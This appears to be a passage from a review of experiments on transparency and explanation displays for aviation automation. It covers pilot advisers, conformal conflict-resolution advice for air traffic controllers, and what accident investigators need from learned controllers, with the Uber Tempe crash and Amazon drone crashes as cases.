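The order in which researchers added the information may also have affected the results. NASA added the percentage before the reasons, while Mercado and colleagues added reasons before uncertainty. If either kind of information is enough to change what people do, whichever is added first will appear to have most of the effect. None of these experiments compared a display that gave reasons but no forecast of the outcome with one that gave the forecast but no reasons, so they can't show which is more useful.

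*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies based on the same model. More informative displays improved performance without necessarily raising workload. They also increased trust, but adding information about uncertainty did not increase it further. An honest statement of uncertainty should sometimes make people trust advice less, so this result isn't necessarily a weakness.

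Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments published up to January 2021, selected from 1,714 search results. Nine were military and only two were from civil aviation. When people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents, more informative displays tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload. They do not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored an agent. Results also varied with the task and with how well designers had integrated the new information into the main display.

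The review weakens the claim that extra information necessarily overloads operators. But it defines transparency as anything that makes an agent's workings visible, including its current state, next action and reasons. A positive result for transparency could therefore come entirely from information other than the reasons.

### Language models and alerts in the simulator

Some newer studies use language models or test prototypes for smaller crews. In *A Pilot Study* (2025), Arnold, Robertson and colleagues recruited 23 pilots to fly a simulated small propeller aircraft from the mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado. The aircraft was at its maximum weight on a very hot day, so it could barely climb.

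One group had LISA, an assistant that used rules and machine learning to compare the flight with past accidents. It gave short, unprompted alerts, such as a reminder to raise the landing gear or a warning about airspeed. The other group could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model with access to aircraft manuals and other aviation material.

On the first flight, the engine produced too little power. The only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the correct response was to abandon the take-off. Eighty percent of the pilots with LISA passed, while everyone with the language model took off and crashed. The second flight had no engine fault, and pilots had two attempts at it. All of those with LISA climbed to a safe height, compared with 36 percent of the others.

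The large difference strongly supports short alerts that arrive unprompted. A pilot who hasn't noticed the engine reading won't think to ask about it, and has little time to type or speak a question during take-off. But LISA and the language model differed in timing, length and content, so the trial can't show which of these mattered most. LISA also drew on accident reports, and the researchers modelled the flights on real accidents, so LISA might do much worse with a new kind of problem.

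Arnold and colleagues attribute two of the crashes directly to false information from the language model. They conclude that a careless design can cause more accidents, but their experiment had no group without an assistant, so they can't show that pilots would have done better alone. Language models have also improved greatly since 2024, though a better model would still have to get the pilot's attention in time.

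In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* (2025), Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz of the German Aerospace Centre showed 14 pilots a tool that ranks airports after a malfunction. The tool marks unsuitable runways in red and explains why when the user points at one. Pilots rated it favourably overall, but they used it in a video meeting and for malfunctions that were not time-critical.

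Pilots ask for explanations when researchers invite comments. Paul and colleagues mention that users of a deep-learning rerouting tool wanted more insight into its suggestions. Dao (2015) describes a NASA simulation in which pilots found a diversion adviser effective under high workload but wanted better explanations from it. These requests show that pilots value explanations, but researchers still have to measure whether explanations improve pilots' decisions.

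### Time pressure, learned systems and previews

| Study | Pilots | Time pressure | Learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 12 | None | No |
| Sadler and colleagues | 12 | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, interviews | 8 | None | No, mock-ups |
| Zhang and colleagues, experiment | 32 | One urgent scenario, no time limit | No |
| Paul and colleagues | 14 | None | No |
| Arnold and colleagues | 23 | Yes | Yes |

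Only two of these six studies put pilots under real time pressure, and only one used a learned system, which gave advice while the pilot flew. The argument that operators need predictability and not explanation is mainly about supervising a learned controller that is flying the aircraft, and none of the six studies had pilots do this.

The recommendations in the 2024 experiment came from a hand-tuned formula. The researchers argue that it combined so many criteria that pilots would find it about as hard to follow as a neural network. That may be true for a pilot reading the display, but the formula would not make the stranger errors that a learned system can, such as reacting to a cloud's shadow on the runway. The pilots therefore only had to catch an ordinary omission.

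Trials that test the effect of only showing pilots what the automation will do next are also hard to find. The percentage displayed in NASA's trials predicted whether a landing would succeed, not what the automation would do next. The chevrons in Auto GCAS do preview the automation's action, but the evidence that they help consists of test pilots' opinions.

Researchers could test these displays directly by having four groups of pilots monitor a learned controller as it flies approaches in a simulator. One group would see only the normal instruments. The others would also see a preview of the next manoeuvre, a short reason, or both. The controller would have to make some mistakes, so that researchers could count both how often pilots overrode a correct action and how often they missed a wrong one.

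Such a trial would need many more pilots than these studies had. If a preview cut the share of pilots who respond wrongly from 50 to 25 percent, researchers would need about 58 pilots in each of four groups, or 232 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. At the €150 that Zhang and colleagues paid each pilot, fees alone would total about €35,000. Researchers could use fewer pilots by having each one try every display, as NASA did, but what pilots learned about the controller from the reasons would help them on later approaches where no reasons were shown.

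## Experiments with explanation displays for air traffic controllers

Pilots in the diversion trials judged advice about their own aircraft, but an air traffic controller has to judge advice about other people's, often while watching a dozen or more. In en-route airspace, where airliners cruise between airports, much of the job is finding and resolving conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that will come too close together unless at least one is redirected. Controllers usually have minutes to resolve a conflict, so they could read a sentence or two about a proposed solution if the rest of the traffic allows.

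### Many ways to resolve one conflict

Suppose two airliners are at the same height, each flying at 450 knots. Their routes cross at right angles and both are 60 nautical miles from the crossing point, so they will reach it together in eight minutes. If the controller turns one of them by an angle *θ* and it holds the new heading, the smallest distance between the two will be

distance = √2 × *D* × sin(*θ*/2)

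Here *D* is how far each aircraft was from the crossing point when the turn began. The formula ignores the time an aircraft takes to turn.

| Time to crossing | *D* | Turn needed to stay 5 miles apart |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 60 miles | 7° |
| 4 minutes | 30 miles | 14° |
| 2 minutes | 15 miles | 27° |

Turning either aircraft left or right gives the same separation, so the controller has four turns to choose from, before considering changes of height or speed.

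*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how controllers choose to resolve a conflict between two aircraft. Many turn one aircraft behind the other, because they can then largely stop watching the pair. Others turn both aircraft slightly, so that neither takes the whole delay. An algorithm might pick whichever solution adds the least distance. All of these solutions can be safe, but a controller may still dislike advice that differs from the solution they prefer.

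Strategic conformance is Westin's term for how well a machine's apparent way of solving problems matches the operator's own. It covers both the solution and the reasoning behind it, but controllers see only the solution and have to infer the reasoning. To resolve a conflict, a machine might turn an aircraft because that saves fuel, when the controller would have turned the same aircraft to keep it clear of a later flight. Because their reasons differ, they could choose different solutions to the next conflict.

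### Controllers judging their own solutions

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested, without building an adviser, whether controllers prefer conformal advice. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. The researchers repeated each traffic scenario four times, rotating the map and renaming the entry and exit points so that the controllers would not recognise it.

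About three weeks later, the same controllers worked with what they thought was automation. Half of its advice was the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half was a colleague's different but workable solution. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

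The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions. They also accepted more advice in heavy traffic (74.6 percent) than in light traffic (57.0 percent), a difference almost as large as the effect of conformance. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean that people agree with a system or that they are too busy to check it.

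The controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (25 percent). They may not always resolve the same conflict the same way, but they would have to be very inconsistent for this to explain all the rejections. They rejected 43.4 percent of their colleagues' solutions. If they rejected their own at the same rate whenever they had changed their minds, and never otherwise, they must have changed their minds on roughly 58 percent of the replays (0.25 ÷ 0.434).

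*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, describes a follow-up that looked for other causes. The researchers tested 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, and examined consistency, prejudice against automation and display design.

Each controller resolved the same right-angle conflict four times to measure consistency. Everyone resolved it the same way at least three times by at least one of four definitions of "the same way". This is a lenient test, since a person choosing at random between two options would pass it 62.5 percent of the time on a single definition. Only three controllers consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Eleven were consistent in a broader sense. Seven of them steered one aircraft behind the other and four steered one in front, regardless of which aircraft they chose.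 A machine that had learned these habits might correctly propose passing behind but pick the wrong aircraft.

To test for prejudice, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, which left almost no variation to analyse. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Whether people feel that a system works as they do can therefore depend partly on how it is labelled.

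The nine trainees compared two versions of a diagram of safe and unsafe headings around an aircraft. One version showed the options at the aircraft's current speed and the other at all its possible speeds. Trainees said the version with all speeds made the reason for a suggested solution easier to understand, but they accepted suggestions equally often with both. They accepted 14 of 18 solutions in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

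### Personal, group and optimal advice

The European project MAHALO used machine learning to generate some of the advice and varied conformance and transparency separately. Transparency here means how much the display shows about the basis for the advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data.

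Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers received three kinds of advice:

- **Personal.** The advice followed the controller's own habits.
- **Group.** A neural network learned from all the controllers' solutions. It received images of the heading diagram and chose which aircraft to turn and by roughly how much.
- **Optimal.** A reinforcement learning agent adjusted the settings of a conventional algorithm to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes. It used none of the controllers' solutions.

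The researchers had planned to train a separate network for each controller, but 36 conflicts gave too little data. Instead, they wrote the personal advice themselves from patterns in each controller's solutions, so the personal adviser, unlike the other two, was not a learned system.

Each kind of advice appeared with three different displays. The simplest showed only a line for the new heading. The second added the heading diagram, and the third also included a text explanation that gave the separation the advice was meant to produce. Controllers saw every combination of advice and display in two conflicts, one with the aircraft crossing at 68 degrees and one at 134 degrees.

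The display had no significant overall effect on any measure, including acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time. If anything, controllers tended to respond less favourably when given more information. The kind of advice mattered, but its effect differed between trials. The table shows which advice controllers agreed with most.

| Conflict | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| 68 degrees | Optimal, above personal and group | Personal and optimal, above group |
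| 134 degrees | No overall difference | Personal and group, above optimal |

The "optimal" advice differed greatly between the countries. In Italy it came 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed for a separation of about 7 miles. In Sweden it came after more than 90 seconds and aimed for about 10.5 miles. The researchers had given the agent different options to choose from in each country, so these trials can't show how controllers respond to optimal advice in general.

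Westin and colleagues then divided the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the one the optimal advice aimed for. Those who were close generally responded to the advice as well or better when the display showed more, while the others tended to respond worse. In one Italian trial with the fullest display, the typical controller in the close group left the advised separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 miles. The researchers made 84 comparisons, covering seven measures across three displays, two conflicts and two countries. Eleven were significant, compared with about four expected by chance.

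If the pattern is real, the explanation helped controllers notice advice that didn't suit them. A designer who wants controllers to accept more advice would consider this a failure, but it is useful if the controllers had good reasons to object. The trial can't show whether they did because it included no deliberately wrong advice, so nobody could count how often an explanation helped a controller catch an error.

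### The solution alone or with its background

ARTIMATION, another European project, compared three ways of presenting a solution. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, reports tests of them with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training.

A genetic algorithm produced the solutions. It starts with many candidate sets of flight paths and scores each on how long any conflicts last, how far the aircraft fly and how many instructions the controller must give. It keeps mostly the best candidates, combines and alters them, and repeats. Engineers wrote the rules for scoring and searching, and the algorithm doesn't train on data, so it isn't learned automation. But a controller would find hundreds of rounds of this search no easier to follow than a neural network's calculations.

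Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied a proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds and then drew the solution they would use. They saw the proposal in one of three forms:

- The "black box" showed the new flight paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added coloured areas that showed where the algorithm had found safe and conflicting paths.
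- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest moment at which the controller could act.

All 11 experts preferred the black box, saying it was straightforward and let them decide faster. Six students said they would use the black box in future, three the heat map and one the storyboard. Across both groups, people reported understanding the black box better than the storyboard and found it more acceptable than either of the other displays. Trust did not differ detectably between the displays.

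The black box previewed what each aircraft would do and how close they would come to each other, but not the background to the choice. The experts' preference for it therefore supports the idea that operators want to know what will happen more than why. However, the black box also resembled the tools they already used, and they had little practice with the other displays. In brain recordings, experts seemed to react more favourably to the storyboard, though this was only a trend. The trial also measured opinions more than the quality of decisions.

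Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations when a controller has very little time, and using them in training, development and reviews of unexpected behaviour. Several participants said that a solution unlike their own made them think twice. One expert was reluctant to accept someone else's solution because it might leave him unable to recover quickly if something went wrong.

### Planning a day ahead and controlling in minutes

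The TAPAS project tested learned systems in two jobs with very different deadlines to find out when controllers need explanations. Operational staff from the Spanish air navigation service took part in both trials, which Valle, Lema and colleagues describe in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*.

The day before the flights, the planning system searched for sectors (the blocks of airspace that controllers manage) where traffic would exceed capacity. A network trained by reinforcement learning then set how long to delay each flight on the ground. A surrogate decision tree supplied arguments for and against each delay.

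The planners found the explanations appropriate but far too detailed for daily work. They thought the detail would probably be useful in training and certification. The system explained its decisions flight by flight, but the planners also wanted to see the effect on a whole sector, such as the total delay. Some solutions relieved several sectors at once, and planners had to accept or reject each of these as a whole. They already trusted a program that allocates delays, although they could not see how it worked, because it solved the problem.

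The tactical system looked ten minutes ahead for conflicts and proposed changes of height, heading or speed. It had also learned by reinforcement learning, but it offered no separate explanation. The display described the conflict and ranked the possible instructions by how likely they were to solve it. Controllers thought this was enough. By default they wanted a single solution, with the option of looking for others, and the few facts they considered essential were:

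- the aircraft involved
- the time until the conflict
- the smallest separation
- the best solution
- when the aircraft should return to its planned route

Controllers tended to accept solutions they disagreed with as long as these removed the conflict. But they also pointed out that the system needed to account for basic facts, such as how high an aircraft can climb. Explaining how the network ranked its options would not have corrected the system's failure to do so.

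Opinions on letting the system carry out its own solutions were mixed, because controllers who only monitor may lose the skill to take over. When the researchers made the system malfunction, the controllers noticed every time and resolved the remaining conflicts. But these controllers were experienced and had not spent years relying on the system.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded all three projects, reported after the planning trial that the results helped confirm that explainability is a key element of trust. After also testing the tactical system, Valle and colleagues concluded that users need to trust the system rather than have explanations, and that this trust comes mainly from seeing it work. The conclusions differ partly because planning and tactical control are different jobs. But both are based on questionnaires, observation and discussion, and neither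 trial compared the same system with and without explanations.

### Guidance and later trials

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which combines findings from members of the MAHALO and ARTIMATION teams, says that highly conformal automation with low transparency brought the greatest benefits. The evidence for this is thin. Conformance had inconsistent effects in MAHALO, more information made no detectable overall difference, and ARTIMATION did not vary conformance.

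The guidelines are more convincing about when to explain. They recommend an explanation when the system and the controller disagree, since a controller who would have done the same thing has little need for one. Under the guidelines, stating the separation that the advice will produce is enough in an urgent situation. They also recommend giving advice before the controller decides what to do, which fits the experiment in which medical staff often settled on a treatment before the recommendation appeared.

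European work on such advisers has continued in the JARVIS project. Unmanned Airspace reports that eight controllers tried its digital assistant for conflict resolution at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, on a simulation platform from Airbus Defence and Space. A trial this small can reveal serious design faults but can't rule out common ones. Even if none of the eight misread the advice, the true share of controllers who would misread it could be as high as 31 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/8)), at 95 percent confidence.

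### Conformance as a route to predictability

With a conformal adviser, controllers could predict the advice by asking themselves what they would do, a method that works poorly with most machines. The controllers at Shannon responded a second faster to their own solutions, which suggests that familiar advice takes less effort to judge. But none of these experiments asked controllers to predict the advice before they saw it. Researchers could easily add this step by asking controllers which aircraft they expect the machine to turn, and in which direction.

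A conformal adviser also has to predict the controller, which is the mutual predictability that Klein and colleagues wanted. Westin and colleagues cite an experiment with 12 novices in which networks trained on a single novice predicted that person's solutions better than networks trained on the whole group. The predictions were best for consistent novices.

A controller's consistency limits how predictable the advice can be. Suppose a controller turns one aircraft behind the other in 80 percent of similar conflicts and in front in 20 percent. An adviser that always proposes passing behind will match the controller 80 percent of the time, while one that reproduces the 80/20 split at random will match only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Designers who want predictable advice should therefore copy a controller's usual choice and leave out the exceptions, unless the controller had a good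 reason for them that the machine can also detect.

The more serious objection is that a machine that copies a controller also copies the controller's mistakes. Suppose a controller chooses badly in 200 of 10,000 conflicts. If an adviser also chooses badly in 200, but independently of the controller, both will be wrong in only about four. In the controller's other bad choices, the disagreement gives the controller a reason to look again. A perfect copy would be wrong in all 200 of the same conflicts and would seem to confirm each mistake. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that conformal advice will sometimes reproduce human errors. Westin also warns that conformance can raise trust regardless of how well a system performs.

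A system that copies a controller well may still save time and effort in heavy traffic, but there is much less reason to buy a machine that can compare thousands of solutions if it proposes the one the controller would have chosen anyway. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend measuring a personalised system's performance separately, however consistent its user is. Advice can also change the habits it is meant to match. MAHALO's advisers always proposed turning one aircraft, although some controllers preferred to turn both slightly. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's summary of the project, warns that such advice may push controllers towards one way of solving a problem.

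Advice that is predictable to one controller may surprise another. Controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over at the end of a shift, so the next controller may inherit a half-finished solution in someone else's style. A published lost-link route avoids this problem because everyone can learn the same one. Westin thinks uniform methods may also suit cockpits better than personal ones.

Westin and colleagues suggest starting with highly conformal advice to build trust, then gradually making it less conformal so that controllers learn better solutions. This could improve performance, but it would make the adviser less predictable just as controllers had begun to rely on it. The changes would also fit badly with EASA's proposed ban on learning during operations, unless the manufacturer planned them in advance and told controllers about each one.

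Letting controllers set the separation they want would avoid much of this. In MAHALO, separation seemed to matter most to how controllers received the optimal advice, and Westin and colleagues propose it as the main adjustable parameter. In the right-angle conflict eight minutes from the crossing, a controller who wants 10.5 miles would get a turn of about 14 degrees, and one who accepts 7 miles would get a turn of about 9 degrees. The machine would still search for the best solution within that limit, and a colleague taking over could read the setting from the display. But the controller would know only how far apart the aircraft will pass, and might still be surprised by which one turns.

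## Explanations for accident investigators

An air traffic controller who dislikes an adviser's solution can reject it without knowing the reason for it. If the controller accepts the solution and two aircraft nearly collide, investigators will want to know the reason, and they may have months to look for it.

Investigators already know what a learned controller did, whereas a pilot supervising one wants to know what it will do next. Investigators ask what the controller sensed, what it computed and why, whether it would do the same again, and what change would prevent a recurrence.

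Investigations under Annex 13, ICAO's standard for accident investigation, aim to prevent accidents, not assign blame, and the NTSB's do the same. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a drone crash, US law bars the use of the agency's accident reports in civil suits for damages, although a separate factual report may be admissible. A court might need to know only that a manufacturer's model caused an accident, but investigators also have to find something about the model, its training or its use that somebody can change.

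### What investigators need

Investigators need a record of the controller's inputs as the controller received them, because the cockpit display may have shown 137 knots while a faulty connection gave the controller 147. If the controller has a memory, such as a running estimate of the wind, investigators also need the contents of that memory, or an unbroken record of inputs from which engineers can recalculate them.

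Accident investigators need the exact version of the model and of the software around it. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones shut off their propellers more than 200 feet above the ground. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* attributes this to faulty readings from lidar, a laser distance sensor, which made the drones register a landing. Rain had made the readings worse, and a software change had made the sensors more sensitive. Investigators who tested only the previous version might have missed the fault. If an airline uses a language model on a supplier's servers, the supplier may have replaced the version involved in an accident before investigators ask for it.

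The training data can show whether the controller was trained on similar conditions. Suppose an accident happened on a wet runway with cloud shadows, and only 12 of 200,000 training approaches combined the two. The shortage of examples is a plausible cause but not a proven one. To test it, engineers could train ten controllers with more of these approaches and ten without, each from different starting weights. If the error recurs in one of the first ten and nine of the second ten, the shortage probably mattered. Retraining only one controller would give much weaker evidence, because retraining can change other behaviour too. If the controller was trained by reinforcement learning, there may be no fixed set of examples, so investigators need the simulator and the reward.

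With the inputs and the right version of the model, engineers can replay the flight through it. The model must be deterministic, and the replay sometimes has to run on the same type of processor used in flight. If the outputs match those recorded in flight, the record is probably complete. If they differ, something is missing from the record, and findings from the replay may not apply to the accident.

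### The Tempe investigation

The most detailed public precedent involves a car. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber gave the NTSB data from the whole trip and a playback of what the sensors had recorded. Investigators used these to work out how the system had classified the woman and what path it had predicted for her.

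| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
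| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking across the road. It assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were and that vehicles and bicycles would generally follow their lane.

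The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed emergency braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the strongest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about five seconds later. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

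The timeline shows what the system detected and predicted, but not why the classification kept changing. Developers usually train classifiers like this one on labelled sensor data, so a full answer might require testing the model itself. Uber fixed an important part of the problem without that answer by changing the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

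This was possible because the system produced named intermediate results, and engineers had written rules for using them. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking commands might have had no classification or predicted path to record. Investigators would have had the images, the commands and many unnamed numbers in between. Designers can make accidents involving a learned flight controller much easier to investigate by having the controller produce intermediate results that people can read, as long as it actually uses them.

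The investigators also depended heavily on Uber for evidence. They could compare the recorded speeds with data from Volvo's own equipment, but it had not recorded what Uber's system detected. In the video, the woman becomes visible about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see considerably better than the video suggests.

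In its six recommendations, the NTSB asked Uber to complete its safety management system and called for closer government oversight of testing. None concerned the classifier. The software was only part of the explanation for the death, since Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one and rarely checked whether operators were watching the road.

Investigators sometimes first have to establish whether the automation was in control. Campbell (2026) reports a recent case in which a driver had overridden it (*NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

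### Testing what would have prevented the crash

Uber simulated the circumstances of the Tempe crash with its software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the simulated crash. But Uber had made several changes by then, so this result alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

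A rough calculation from the recorded speeds can distinguish between some of the possible explanations for the crash. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the woman. If the software had started braking immediately but kept its limit on how quickly the braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. With the higher limit that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. To avoid the collision, the system would have had to predict her path earlier.

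Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. It tried 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done worse. But varying her movement was sensible, because a change that works for only one path may not prevent future accidents.

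### How tests on a replay can mislead

When part of the system is a trained network, engineers can change its recorded inputs and see how its output changes. Suppose a learned controller sets thrust too low at 300 feet and the aircraft lands short of the runway. The runway was wet, and a cloud's shadow lay across it. Engineers edit the recorded camera image and rerun the controller, with these invented results:

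| Runway in the image | Thrust command |
|---|---|
| Wet, with shadow (as recorded) | 22% |
| Wet, no shadow | 24% |
| Dry, with shadow | 23% |
| Dry, no shadow | 50% |

Either the shadow or the water was enough to cause the low thrust, so removing only one of them barely changes the command. An engineer who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered, and would discover their effect only by removing both.

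Feature attribution gives a different false impression. The Shapley values are −14.5 percentage points for the shadow and −13.5 for the water, which add up to the whole drop in commanded thrust from 50 to 22 percent. The second row of the table shows that training the controller to ignore shadows would raise the command to only 24 percent, not the 36.5 percent a manufacturer might expect from the Shapley values. A saliency map would be even less helpful, because the water and the shadow cover the same pixels.

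Attribution also depends on what the program uses as a typical input. If its typical images come from an airport where the runway is nearly always wet, it will compare one wet runway with another and give the water almost no importance. Two teams that choose different typical images could therefore use the same method on the same accident and blame different things.

Edited images can cause errors of their own. If erasing the shadow leaves an unnaturally smooth grey patch, the controller may react to the patch. Engineers can check for this by making similar edits to images from ordinary approaches, where the command should hardly change. They can also look for real images of the same runway without a shadow.

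Even a careful edit to the recorded inputs shows only what the controller would have commanded at that moment. With 50 percent thrust, the aircraft would soon have been faster and higher than it was in the accident, so the later recorded inputs would no longer apply. Engineers need a simulator to find out whether it would have reached the runway, and the answer depends on how well the simulator represents the aircraft and the wind.

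Investigators can estimate how often the error would recur by running the controller on recordings from other flights. Suppose it sets thrust too low on 30 of 2,000 wet approaches and on 1 of 20,000 dry approaches without shadows. Water is clearly associated with the error, but something else must matter too, because the controller handled the other 1,970 wet approaches normally. The airline could stop using the controller on wet runways while engineers look for the other cause.

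### What EASA wants systems to record

EASA's 2024 concept paper lists safety investigators, along with engineers and certification authorities, among the people who need a deeper understanding of an AI system than its operators do. Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 cover their needs:

- **EXP-01 to EXP-03.** The applicant identifies who needs explanations other than the operators, what they need to understand, and which methods will provide this.
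- **EXP-04 to EXP-08.** The system monitors its inputs, outputs and confidence levels, and makes the results available for recording.
- **EXP-09.** The applicant provides a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight.

EASA expects these objectives to apply at every level of automation, with the details depending mainly on how serious a failure could be. Even the manufacturer of a fully autonomous aircraft would have to consider what investigators would need.

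The recording should start no later than the AI system and continue for as long as the system operates. Investigators should be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, and to identify unexpected behaviour or a breakdown in cooperation with the operator. This may require voice recordings or images of the operator's workstation. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and hold its data for a long time without power. The applicant also has to supply the tools and documents needed to read the data.

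This guidance calls for inputs and outputs, but not explicitly for internal states. An exact replay may need those states, any random numbers and the timing of each camera image.

EASA is less specific about explanation methods. It lists methods such as saliency maps and simpler local approximations of a model, but calls the list illustrative and expects research to change it. A manufacturer could follow the guidance and still give investigators a saliency map that points them to the wrong cause. The recorded inputs and a working copy of the model are more useful, because investigators can use them to test any explanation the manufacturer offers.

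These objectives may affect binding rules, since EASA decided to base its rulemaking on this version of the concept paper.

### The limits of flight recorders

Airliners already carry a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder, which stores at least 25 hours of readings such as speed, height and control positions. Neither was designed with neural networks in mind. A common data format holds up to 1,024 values a second at 12 bits each, so 25 hours take about 138 megabytes. A camera that takes 50 one-megapixel colour images a second produces about 150 megabytes a second, or 13.5 terabytes in 25 hours.

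Keeping only the last 30 minutes would reduce this to 270 gigabytes. Video compression would reduce it much further but discard details that may have affected the controller, so a replay might not match the flight. Designers could avoid the mismatch by giving the controller the same compressed images that the recorder stores.

Recorders also have to take readings often enough to capture rapid changes. In Tempe the classification changed several times in just over a second. A recorder that stored it once a second would have captured one or two of those values, and investigators might not have noticed that the classification was alternating.

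Robots usually have no equivalent of a flight recorder. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot and autonomous system continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states. They wanted the recordings to help establish responsibility as well as causes, which goes beyond Annex 13. The same data can serve both purposes, but a company that expects a lawsuit has less reason to volunteer anything the rules don't require.

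Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes how the project that followed built black boxes for two kinds of robot and then drafted an open standard. Winfield, Derval and colleagues (2024) staged a mock accident in which a volunteer wore an upper-body exoskeleton. Other volunteers acted as investigators and combined the recorded data with interviews of the wearer and witnesses. Flight investigators also need both data and interviews, because a controller's data can't show what the pilot expected the controller to do.

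IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 to 5, separately for different groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. A flight controller could therefore score high for investigators because it records everything they need, but low for pilots because it gives them very little information during the flight.

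### Recent drone and aircraft crashes

No public aviation investigation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have explained a decision by a learned component. The closest cases involve Amazon's delivery drones, which detect obstacles and other aircraft, but the public findings don't show whether the software involved was learned.

In February 2025, Amazon was testing a drone's emergency landing function in Pendleton, Oregon. While the drone hovered over the delivery area, an employee deliberately flew a second drone above it. The first drone detected the second and descended, hit a cart the testers had placed there, and came to rest on the ground. It then unexpectedly took off again, began to swing, and crashed.

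The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Its five-page report does not explain how the detection software worked, why the drone descended onto the cart or why it took off again. The NTSB did not travel to the site, and a short report is reasonable for a test crash that injured nobody. But another manufacturer could learn little from this report about how to prevent a similar failure.

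On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane near Tolleson, Arizona. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the agency's records, Amazon's ground crew had checked the area for obstacles at 6:58 that morning. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at about 9:49. The second drone hit while the crane operator was still assessing the damage, which strongly suggests that the system could repeat the mistake.

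The published account gives the first drone's height and route but not whether its sensors detected the crane. Amazon normally checked for obstacles only twice a day, so more frequent checks are an obvious precaution. But without the sensor data, outsiders can't tell whether the detection software also needs to change. The drone might have failed to detect the crane, or detected it but miscalculated its position, and these faults would need different corrections.

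Betz (2026) reports in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that federal authorities are investigating another crash, in which an Amazon drone hit a cable and a garage in suburban Detroit in November 2026. The manufacturer of the YFQ-42, an uncrewed combat aircraft, blamed an April 2026 crash on a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026). That autopilot may not have been a learned one.

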